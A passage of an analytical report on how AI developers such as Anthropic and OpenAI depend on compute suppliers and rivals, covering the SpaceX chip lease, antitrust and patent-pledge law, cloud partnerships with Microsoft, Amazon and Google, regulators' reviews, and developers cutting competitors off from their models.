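Suppose that when Musk posted the pledge, he had already decided to take the chips back. People who bought SpaceX shares believing the rental income was safe, and lost money when the cut-off became public, would have a plausible claim. If he meant the pledge and changed his mind six months later, they probably would not. SpaceX would also point out that it had disclosed the 90-day exit in its prospectus.

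This law applies to social media posts, and Musk has been sued under it. In 2018 he posted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle with the SEC, and he gave up the chairmanship. Investors sued him separately and lost in 2023. The jury found him not liable, although the judge had already ruled that the posts were untrue and reckless.

Securities law probably helped Anthropic's position mainly by getting information published. SpaceX expanded its description of the Anthropic agreement while the SEC was reviewing its prospectus. National Law Review's *The SEC's Review of SpaceX* could not confidently attribute the change to the SEC, since the deal itself was new. The SEC's first letter to SpaceX contained 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in a recent survey.

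### No general duty to deal with rivals

US law has long let companies choose their customers, and the Supreme Court reaffirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* in 2004. If antitrust law required SpaceX to supply its competitors, Anthropic could rely on that duty without Musk's promise.

Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and a 1996 telecommunications law required it to share the network with competitors. A law firm that bought its phone service from one of them, AT&T, sued, claiming that Verizon was filling rivals' orders badly to keep its own customers. The Supreme Court held that the firm had no antitrust claim. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage companies from building valuable things, and that courts are poorly suited to setting the price and terms of a sale. Verizon's duties to share came from the telecommunications law, and breaking them did not by itself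 violate antitrust law.

The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. They had sold a joint ticket to all four for years, but the larger company ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands lift tickets for a replacement package, even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of $2.5 million, which antitrust law automatically tripled.

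The larger company had given up previously profitable sales and could not offer a convincing business reason, so the jury could conclude that it was accepting a loss to weaken its rival. In *Trinko* the Court described the case as at or near the outer boundary of this kind of liability. Lower courts have since applied it narrowly.

A cut-off of Anthropic would meet some of the conditions in *Aspen Skiing* and probably fail others.

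| What Anthropic would have to show | How the SpaceX lease compares |
|---|---|
| SpaceX has monopoly power, or is dangerously close to getting it | Doubtful. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out compute, and Grok is not close to dominating AI models |
| The companies had dealt with each other voluntarily and profitably | Yes |
| SpaceX gave up profit in order to exclude a rival | Depends on what it did with the chips |
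| Competition suffered, as well as Anthropic | Possible if Claude became much worse or scarcer |

SpaceX's position on the third condition would be weakest if it left the chips idle or rented them to someone else for less than Anthropic had offered. If it used them to train Grok, it would have an ordinary business reason for taking them back, and judges would be reluctant to second-guess a company that wanted to use its own computers.

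Monopoly power is probably the hardest condition to prove. Anthropic could argue for a narrow market, such as very large blocks of advanced chips available within 90 days. Few sellers compete in that market, but a court might think it had been defined to fit the lawsuit.

Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a commentary on AI developers and the application companies that buy from them, reaches a similar view of the law: refusing to deal with a competitor isn't necessarily illegal, even for a monopolist. It sees less danger where the customer can switch, as many application companies can by moving to another model. That is less reassuring for compute, because a software company may be able to change models within weeks, while Anthropic would have to find several hundred thousand installed chips.

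Brookings favours a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, but says Congress would have to pass a new law and is unlikely to do so now.

Antitrust law offers even less protection against a price rise. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic e SpaceX*, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya has described how SpaceX could use a worsening shortage by giving Anthropic 90 days' notice and then asking two or three times the price. Doubling the full October fee would bring it to about $6.2 billion a month, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. This would be a textbook case of hold-up, but it would probably be lawful, since US antitrust law does not forbid a high price as such and the contract allows either side to leave and bargain again.

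### What patent pledges show

Companies have been making public promises to competitors about patents for decades. In one of the best known, Musk announced in a June 2014 blog post that his company Tesla would not start patent lawsuits against anyone who wanted to use its technology "in good faith". The post did not define the phrase.

Tesla later published a fuller version of the pledge, which it called irrevocable and legally binding on itself and its successors. Under its definition of good faith, a company loses protection if it asserts any intellectual property right against Tesla, asserts a patent against anyone else's electric vehicle technology, challenges a Tesla patent, or sells a knock-off of a Tesla product.

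A rival carmaker with valuable patents of its own gives up a lot under these conditions, because it can use Tesla's patents safely only if it gives up the right to sue Tesla over its own. The pledge is therefore closer to an offer to exchange rights than to a gift. That probably makes it easier to enforce, since a court can identify what Tesla wanted in return.

Jorge Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, found in *Patent Pledges* (2015) that the usual legal theories fit such promises badly. The acceptance and exchange that a contract requires are hard to show, and promissory estoppel requires each user to prove that it knew about the pledge and relied on it. In related work, he proposed that courts presume reliance when a company makes a public pledge to a whole market, much as they sometimes presume that investors relied on public information about a share. US courts have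 not generally adopted this approach.

Even without a binding contract, a company that Tesla sued for patent infringement would have a reasonable defence. Patent law bars a claim if the patent owner's misleading conduct led the other side to believe the owner would not enforce the patent, and the other side relied on that belief and would be harmed if the claim went ahead. A written promise not to sue is good evidence of such conduct.

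Anthropic would be in a harder position than that company. Someone who relies on a patent pledge asks the court to dismiss a lawsuit, while Anthropic would be asking a court to make SpaceX keep supplying chips against the terms of a signed contract. Contreras's presumption would not help Anthropic much either, because it is meant for large markets of strangers who can't each negotiate with the patent owner, and Anthropic negotiates with SpaceX directly.

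Still, Tesla showed how a company can strengthen a loose public statement. It wrote down who was protected and on what conditions, and stated that it meant to be bound. SpaceX has published nothing similar about Anthropic.

### Musk's record with competitors

Musk cited Tesla's patents as evidence of his fairness, along with its Supercharger network and SpaceX's launches for competing satellite companies. The patent pledge only partly supports him. Tesla did open its technology to rivals, but calling it "open sourced" overstates a conditional promise not to sue.

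Tesla launched the Supercharger network in 2012 and mostly kept it for its own cars in the United States until 2023, when it agreed to admit other makers' cars, beginning with Ford. Tesla stood to gain commercially, because drivers of other cars pay to charge and federal subsidies were available for chargers they could use. In April 2024 Musk dismissed most of the charging team, about 500 people, while other carmakers were still waiting for access. Tesla later rehired some of the team and continued to admit rivals. Overall, Tesla cooperated with its rivals, though the dismissals show how suddenly Musk can unsettle partners without cutting them off.

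Musk's claim about the launches matters more for Anthropic. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026) quotes him as writing that the launches involve "no increase in price or use of unfair terms".

SpaceX has launched satellites for competitors. OneWeb, which runs a satellite internet network, turned to SpaceX in 2022 after suspending its contract for Russian Soyuz rockets over the invasion of Ukraine. Globalstar and Rivada Space Networks also bought launches. According to The Space Review, SpaceX sales executive Tom Ochinero told an industry panel that missions for Starlink, SpaceX's own satellite internet service, "will move out of the way as needed". If SpaceX does this, it gives some rivals scheduling priority over its own business.

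SpaceX's terms for launching competitors' satellites are more doubtful. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that SpaceX had asked OneWeb and Kepler Communications to share their rights to radio spectrum before it agreed to launch their satellites. Spectrum is the range of frequencies that satellite companies, including Starlink, need to reach their customers. KSL's *SpaceX uses dominance in rocket launches to boost Starlink* adds that lawyers had met the Justice Department's antitrust division in the preceding months. Gizmodo dates the request to OneWeb to 2022, during its launch negotiations.

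That year the two companies also sent a joint letter asking the US communications regulator to disregard their earlier objections to each other's spectrum plans. Behind the Black's *The battlelines and alliances shift over big satellite constellations in space* guesses, without offering direct evidence, that SpaceX demanded an end to the dispute in return for the launches.

There is also an innocent explanation. Satellite operators using nearby frequencies have to coordinate anyway, and two companies already negotiating a launch might sensibly settle both matters at once. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Lennighan (2024), in *SpaceX accused of forcing spectrum-sharing deals*, warned that there was little information available.

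If the report is right, SpaceX can charge a rival the normal price and still use the rival's dependence to get something else. Musk's claim about price could then be true even though his claim about terms was false. His pledge to Anthropic rules out only a damaging cut-off, so SpaceX could keep the pledge and still ask Anthropic for a concession that helped Grok.

Musk also wrote that even his worst enemies can attack him on X. That may be true, but X has treated competitors less generously than critics. In December 2022 the company, then called Twitter, banned users from promoting their accounts on rival networks including Facebook and Mastodon, then dropped the policy within about a day. In April 2023 it restricted posts linking to Substack, a newsletter platform that had just announced a competing service, and eased the restrictions after a few days. In both cases, a company Musk controlled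 used rivals' dependence on it against them.

### From a post to a regulator's condition

A company that wants more than a rival's goodwill can ask for several kinds of protection. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | What the dependent company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Usually nobody, though the SEC or investors may act if the speaker lied | A public record to complain about |
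| Published policy | Sometimes the FTC, or a customer whose contract includes the policy | Clearer terms, and advance warning if they change |
| Notice period | The customer | Time to move |
| Non-cancellable term | The customer | Supply until a fixed date, or compensation |
| Damages clause | The customer | An agreed sum that makes breaking the contract expensive |
| Regulator's condition | A regulator or court | Continued supply, with penalties for disobedience |

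The order depends on the details. Two years' notice would protect Anthropic better than a non-cancellable term with two months left to run.

A "non-cancellable" contract can also protect the supplier more than the customer. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters estimate from September that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of a planned $518 billion in compute spending, or would have to pay for it regardless of use. Those terms set what Anthropic owes, but judging how secure its supply is would require knowing what a supplier must pay if it fails to deliver.

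A damages clause protects a customer better than a non-cancellable term because judges seldom order a company to go on performing a complicated service. A supplier that breaks its contract normally pays compensation instead, and commercial contracts often cap that compensation and exclude the customer's lost profits. If the cap is low, a supplier could find it worthwhile to break even a ten-year commitment. A clause that fixes a substantial sum in advance removes much of that temptation, though courts will enforce it only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment.

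A regulator's condition can go further and require a company to keep supplying its competitors. In 2011 Google bought ITA Software, whose flight-search system several competing travel sites used. The Justice Department allowed the purchase on condition that Google keep licensing the software to those sites on reasonable terms for five years, and a court made the condition binding. Such conditions expire, however, and in 2018, after this one had ended, Google shut down a version of the service it had offered to outside developers.

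Regulators usually need an event such as a merger or a lawsuit before they can impose a condition, and an ordinary lease between two companies doesn't give them that opportunity.

Microsoft went from a public promise to binding commitments while buying the games company Activision Blizzard. Competitors feared that it would withhold *Call of Duty*, and Microsoft first promised publicly not to. It then signed ten-year contracts with Nintendo and Nvidia in early 2023. That May, the European Commission approved the purchase on the condition that Microsoft offer ten-year licences for cloud gaming. Microsoft strengthened its promise because it needed regulators' permission. SpaceX has had no comparable reason to give Anthropic a stronger commitment than it already has.

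### Can lost revenue and reputation do the same work?

The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businesspeople and lawyers, mostly in Wisconsin, for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). He found that companies often settled disputes without suing or even mentioning the contract, because they wanted to keep trading and cared what others in the industry thought of them.

SpaceX has strong reasons of this kind to treat Anthropic well. According to IBTimes UK, Morningstar analyst Nicolas Owens told the *New York Times* that renting out compute brings in much more money than Grok. SpaceX will also need tenants for the capacity it plans to add in 2027, and they would look closely at how it had treated Anthropic.

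A simple inequality shows when these reasons are strong enough. SpaceX gains from a cut-off only if

*G > T × (r − s) + L*

where *G* is the extra profit its own AI business would make, *T* is the number of months Anthropic would otherwise have stayed, *r* is Anthropic's monthly rent, *s* is the monthly rent from replacement tenants, and *L* is the value of future business lost through a damaged reputation.

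At the full October fee, *r* is about $3.1 billion. In November SpaceX was reportedly offering older chips at about 23% below a recent market price. If it had to give the same discount on everything Anthropic rents, it would lose roughly $0.7 billion a month, or more than $8 billion a year. Each month the chips stood empty would cost it the full $3.1 billion, so Grok would have to gain a great deal to justify the loss.

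In a severe shortage, new tenants might pay more than Anthropic (*s* > *r*), and SpaceX would then profit from the cut-off even if Grok gained nothing. The prospect of losing Anthropic's rent would then not deter SpaceX. If SpaceX kept the chips for Grok instead, it would receive no replacement rent, and *G* would have to cover the whole loss.

Reputation is also a limited safeguard, because outsiders may not be able to tell a hostile cut-off from an ordinary business decision. Musk has warned since May that SpaceX might need the chips, so SpaceX could give that as its reason and other customers could believe it. Customers may also have few alternatives to SpaceX. Gizmodo noted that Amazon was going to use SpaceX rockets for its own satellite network, despite competing directly with Starlink. OneWeb turned to SpaceX after losing its Russian rockets. Anthropic could be in a similar position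 early in 2027.

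## How do the large cloud companies treat the AI developers they supply and compete with?

SpaceX will soon be able to end its agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, but the three largest cloud companies have multi-year contracts with AI developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own shares in developers they supply, sell those developers' models and train their own. The long contracts make a sudden cut-off unlikely, so a developer has more reason to worry about what its cloud supplier can learn about it and what the supplier can demand when the developer needs its consent.

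### How a cloud partnership works

The fullest account of these deals is an FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The FTC had ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships in January 2024. The report, published a year later, describes the terms and draws on internal documents dating up to September 2024. Because of confidentiality rules, it often doesn't name the company concerned.

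A partnership usually starts with an investment, and the developer promises to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending. According to press reports they collected, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic by early 2025, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. The investor's risk is limited. One cloud company noted internally that it could rent the computers to others or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

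Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic now cover only a minority of what it must spend with them. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and committed up to $15 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Google has invested about $23 billion and committed a further $20 billion. Even if Anthropic spent each company's entire investment with that company, it would cover about 30% of its minimum commitment to Amazon and 35% of its commitment to Google. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

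The cloud company may also get several other rights:

- Exclusivity. The developer can use only one cloud, or sell its models only through that cloud. A right of first refusal is weaker, because the developer can go elsewhere if its partner declines to supply what it needs.
- Parity. The developer has to offer its partner's customers the same models and features that it offers its own. In at least one partnership, the developer couldn't release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud.
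- A revenue share. The cloud company receives a percentage of the developer's sales, including sales it had no part in.
- Access to technology. The cloud company can study, test or sell the developer's models, and the two may place engineers in each other's teams. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete.

In return, the developer gets scarce compute, often at a large discount, and access to the cloud company's business customers. For a young company with no data centres, that can be well worth losing some independence.

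### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI was a small research laboratory. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* recounts that Microsoft's Azure became the only cloud OpenAI could use, and that Microsoft became the only outside supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses. The companies reaffirmed the exclusivity in 2023 and have loosened it three times since.

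Some of the terms depended on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

| Date | Where OpenAI could get compute | Which other companies could sell access to its models | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure only | Microsoft only | Microsoft invests $1bn |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declines to supply new capacity | Microsoft only | OpenAI makes a large new Azure commitment |
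| October 2025 | Anywhere | Microsoft only, until experts confirm AGI | OpenAI commits to buy another $250bn from Azure; Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI and a licence to its technology until 2032 |
| April 2026 | Anywhere | Any cloud company, but products launch first on Azure | Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive; OpenAI's revenue share ends in 2030 and has a cap |

The exclusivity came under strain because OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft could supply. In October 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was providing servers too slowly. The delays may not have been deliberate, since Microsoft had told investors in July that it was short of AI capacity. But exclusivity made them more harmful because OpenAI could not freely rent servers from another provider.

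Microsoft's bargaining position was strongest in 2025. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its commercial arm, which capped investors' profits, into a company without a cap. Some of the funding OpenAI had been promised depended on finishing the change by the end of the year. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. The companies reached an agreement in October after almost a year of difficult talks.

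This resembles hold-up, because OpenAI could not easily proceed without Microsoft, and Microsoft secured valuable terms before agreeing. But it is a fairly mild example, since Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion under the old structure and had a legitimate interest in what replaced it. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on compute.

OpenAI soon used its new freedom to make a deal with Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, AWS, according to the news site Index.vn. AWS also became the only outside cloud that could distribute Frontier, an OpenAI product for businesses. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). In an April memo, OpenAI's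 chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among businesses.

Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter on 27 April, on terms set out in both Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud. In exchange, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue, and reaching AGI would no longer affect those payments.

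According to Quartz (2026), an unnamed source told CNBC that OpenAI would keep paying 20% of its revenue, although neither company has publicly confirmed the figure. Particle News, an aggregator, puts the cap on total payments at $38 billion. If both figures are right, OpenAI would reach the cap after about $190 billion of revenue.

The cap could change how Microsoft treats OpenAI. Until OpenAI reaches it, Microsoft would receive about 20 cents of every dollar OpenAI earns, even from customers on Amazon's cloud. After that, Microsoft will benefit from those sales only as a shareholder, so it will have more to gain by steering customers towards its own models, which it is already building. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes how the revised partnership left Microsoft free to compete with OpenAI directly.

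For now, Microsoft would lose a lot of money if it harmed OpenAI. It earned $10 billion from their commercial agreements between July and September 2026, almost 11% of its total revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The quarterly average in the previous financial year was about $6 billion. Microsoft also owned 24% of OpenAI at the end of September. In August, Corden concluded from company filings that OpenAI accounted for most of Microsoft's AI revenue (*"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, 2026). Microsoft therefore has good reason to develop alternatives, but also to keep OpenAI healthy in the meantime.

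### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic has spread its business more widely. It calls AWS its main provider for training and cloud services, but it has promised to spend more with Google over a shorter period. Neither company has the exclusivity with Anthropic that Microsoft had with OpenAI.

Amazon and Google have both made some of their funding for Anthropic conditional. Amazon will release its remaining $15 billion in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches certain levels of computing capacity, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic blacked out the capacity levels and revenue targets, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon's funding could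 also be delayed if Amazon delivers computing capacity late.

Anthropic owes AWS the agreed minimum even if it uses less. But Sean points out that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity, which gives it some protection. It would not have to pay for computers that never arrived, though that would not make up for a delayed training run.

Amazon and Google have little formal control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the shareholder vote on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally chooses most of the board. Amazon has no board seat or board observer. It also declined to waive a limit on its ownership before the November share offering. If it had converted all its notes into shares, it would have owned 23.8% of Anthropic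 instead of roughly 15%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

Control over sales gives the cloud companies more practical influence. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. In the same half-year, Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If all the increase went to the three cloud companies, they kept about a third of what their customers spent on Claude. The share may be lower, because the fees cover other partners too.

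A fee of that size gives a cloud company a reason to promote Claude, since it earns a large margin without paying to develop the model. The cloud company also has bargaining power, because Anthropic would struggle to quickly replace the sales it makes through that company.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and that moving its work elsewhere would be costly and slow. According to Financial Express, Anthropic also says it competes for compute with much richer companies that develop rival models.

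### Selling rival models side by side

Microsoft began offering Anthropic's Claude in its Copilot assistant for office software in September 2025, alongside OpenAI's models. Two months later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By early November 2026 Anthropic's minimum commitment had grown to $44.9 billion, Sean reports. Amazon likewise added a partnership with OpenAI to its existing one with Anthropic.

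Each developer now has more ways to reach customers, but its main cloud partner also has a financial interest in its closest rival. Amazon could lose money by harming either developer. It could also use each developer's desire for prominent placement to seek a better price from the other.

A cloud company that sells several models can serve customers who want a choice, and it keeps their business when the best model changes. This is a good reason to expect the companies to keep selling their rivals' models, but a weaker reason to expect equal treatment, since a company can sell a rival's model and still favor its own.

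### What did the competition authorities find?

FTC staff were concerned that the partnerships could leave other developers with less compute and fewer skilled staff, make it harder for partners to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. When the agency released the staff's report, its chair, Lina Khan, said such deals could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need.

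Staff did not decide whether anyone had broken the law. They wrote that a proper assessment would have to consider what substitutes were available, how important the product was to competition, and how strongly cloud companies and developers competed. It would also need evidence from companies outside the study.

US law has several relevant tests:

- A purchase of shares is unlawful if its effect may be to lessen competition substantially.
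- An exclusive contract is usually lawful unless it closes a substantial part of a market to competitors and does more harm than good.
- The same person generally can't be a director of two competing companies.

Staff noted that one person had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. That person, the investor Reid Hoffman, left OpenAI's board in 2023. Microsoft gave up a non-voting observer's seat on the same board in July 2024, while authorities were examining the partnership. Regulators can therefore influence such arrangements without a ruling.

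Republican commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman days after the report came out, agreed with some of it and dissented from the rest. His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) stressed AI's potential to drive growth and innovation. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) described the findings about cloud companies' power as still notable after the change of leadership. The Lexington Institute's critical commentary, *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, argued that the study had found nothing disturbing. The commentary is right that FTC staff established no violation, but they had not set out to judge whether there was one, so the result does little to clear the companies.

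The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether the partnerships counted as mergers. A partnership counts only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's business policy. At the time, the target also generally needed UK revenue above £70 million, or the companies together had to supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK. The CMA first checks whether a deal meets these conditions, and only if it does, considers whether the deal would substantially reduce competition.

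None of the three main partnerships got that far:

- In September 2024 the CMA decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not meet the size tests.
- That November it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.
- In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved to outright control, which would have counted as a new merger. The CMA warned that this was not a clean bill of health on competition.

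The European Commission similarly found in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. These decisions about ownership don't settle whether a developer is safe from its supplier, because a cloud company can exploit a customer's dependence without owning a stake in the customer.

Later antitrust action has mostly concerned the cloud companies' wider businesses. In November 2024, after winning a monopoly case over Google's search engine, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. The sale might have freed Anthropic from a rival's influence, but Anthropic objected that it would be harmed, and the department dropped the request in March 2025.

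The press reported in late 2024 that the FTC had begun investigating Microsoft's cloud, software licensing and AI businesses. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended that the agency consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. That November the European Commission began examining whether AWS and Azure should face the EU's rules for dominant digital platforms. Tougher rules for cloud companies could help AI developers as well as other customers.

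US policy has also moved towards lighter regulation. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to ensure that they did not unduly burden AI innovation.

### Has a cloud supplier used its position against a developer?

The record contains some real examples of pressure and access to sensitive information. It is much thinner on deliberate harm.

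| Concern | What the record shows | What would still have to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Using the need for consent to win better terms | Microsoft gained shares, spending commitments and technology rights when OpenAI restructured | That the bargain was unlawful or unfair, given Microsoft's investment |
| Denying compute to other developers | In 2023 one cloud company could not serve a growing number of start-ups | That it turned them away to protect its partner or its own models |
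| Exploiting a partner's information | At least one cloud company planned to train its models on its partner's outputs | That it went beyond what the partner had agreed to, or took customers from it |
| Favouring its own models | Anthropic lists this as a risk | That a supplier steered customers away from Claude |

The cloud company that refused compute to start-ups may have had an ordinary commercial reason. It wrote that the start-ups needed short bursts of capacity and could not commit to long contracts, and any supplier facing a shortage might prefer large customers with long commitments. The effect on a start-up was still severe, and it shows how partnerships can unintentionally harm developers outside them.

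The evidence about what cloud companies learn from their partners is more worrying. One cloud company could see weekly trends in its partner's revenue, and one document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. A company can also give its own model some of the abilities of a partner's model by training on that model's outputs, which is called distillation. The partner may have agreed to this in return for money or compute, and the published report doesn't identify the companies or show what the training achieved.

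In October 2025, a group of ChatGPT subscribers also tried to hold Microsoft responsible for its old exclusivity with OpenAI. Their proposed class action, which OpenAI did not join, alleged that Microsoft had restricted OpenAI's supply of compute and so raised the price of ChatGPT.

Cloud companies make money from every AI developer they supply, which gives them a good reason not to cut off a rival. For example, Microsoft sold access to Claude while it owned about a quarter of OpenAI, and Google decided to supply Anthropic with chips that it could have kept for Gemini.

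That defence protects a developer's information less well. A cloud company that stopped supplying a developer would immediately lose the developer's payments. But if it used the developer's confidential data to plan a competing product, the developer might never find out and so might keep paying. Contracts can forbid this, but a ban is useful only if the developer can check who has seen the data and what they did with it.

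### Does having several suppliers protect a developer?

OpenAI's experience shows why developers want more than one supplier. While Azure was its only source of compute, OpenAI had to wait for Microsoft to build more capacity. It has since signed contracts with Oracle, Amazon and others, so Microsoft can no longer limit OpenAI's growth simply by building slowly.

Having several suppliers probably protects a developer's sales better than its access to compute. If Amazon gave Claude a worse position in its marketplace, many customers could buy it from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself. Moving Anthropic's computing work to another supplier is harder, because Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips need different software. The new supplier would also need to have spare chips when Anthropic needed them.

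Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, says in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that Anthropic's range of suppliers gives it more room for error than a smaller developer has. But he distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that already has power and permits. If a project runs late, Anthropic may have to limit customers' use or buy expensive compute elsewhere, however many contracts it holds.

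Long-term spending commitments also reduce the value of having alternatives. By early November 2026, Anthropic had promised the three cloud companies a combined total of at least $276.2 billion. If it grew unhappy with Amazon, it could send new work to Google, but it would still owe Amazon the minimum it had promised. Its threat to leave is therefore most useful before it signs a contract or when it is choosing where to buy additional compute.

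A developer also cannot escape a general chip shortage by adding suppliers that all depend on TSMC, which Anthropic says has at times been unable to meet demand. In such a shortage, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would all have to choose between supplying chips for their customers' models and for their own.

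## When do developers cut rivals off from their models, and why?

AI developers sell access to their models, and some of the buyers compete with them or are bought by a competitor. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have moved to stop serving such customers. They have said that selling to a competitor makes no sense, that the customer broke their terms, or that they could not trust its owner. Most of the customers could switch to another model, so the lasting damage was usually small, but one had less than a week to switch.

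### What the terms of service forbid

Large developers commonly restrict what competitors may do with their models. The table's wording for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI comes from the terms that Brookings quotes.

| Company | Main restriction |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers may not build a competing product or service, train competing models or resell access without its approval |
| Google | Customers may not use its developer services to build models that compete with them |
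| OpenAI | Customers may not use its models' output to develop competing models |
| Microsoft | Users of its consumer AI services may not use them to create, train or improve any other AI service |
| Meta | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need its permission to use its downloadable Llama models |

Anthropic's terms are the most threatening to application companies because they cover competing products as well as competing models. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, Claude Code, so its terms, read literally, let it cut off anyone who uses Claude to build another. In practice, it supplies several such companies. Semafor's *SpaceX wins big with Cursor* describes Cursor, a direct competitor of Claude Code, as one of Anthropic's biggest customers. A customer therefore can't tell from the terms whether Anthropic will tolerate it as a competitor.

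Meta used to forbid customers from using Llama's output to improve other language models. It dropped that ban in 2024 but kept the limit in Llama's license on a customer's number of users, which mainly affects Meta's largest rivals.

### Who has lost access to Claude?

Windsurf sold a coding assistant that let programmers choose among models from several developers. In early May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3 capacity that Windsurf bought from it directly. Anthropic gave less than a week's notice, according to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025), written before Cognition bought the company.

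Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. It found some through other companies that host Claude, but not enough. It removed direct access to Claude 3 for users on its free plan and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. *AI Neutrality*, a policy paper from Vanderbilt University (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), cites press reports of frustrated users leaving for competing products.

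When Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was taking Windsurf over, it first said it was prioritizing lasting partnerships. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, then said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of compute, but the takeover reports were the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

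OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, and Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy what remained of the company. Two days after news of the deal, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic may have found more chips in the meantime, but the timing suggests that it mainly objected to OpenAI.

Ramzanali and Rajan suspect Anthropic had another motive, protecting Claude Code. That would explain why Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access but not why it restored it, since Windsurf still competed with Claude Code under its new owner.

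On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had withdrawn OpenAI's API access. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models in coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation of its terms.

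OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard practice in the industry, according to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025). In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, OpenAI called the decision disappointing and added that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

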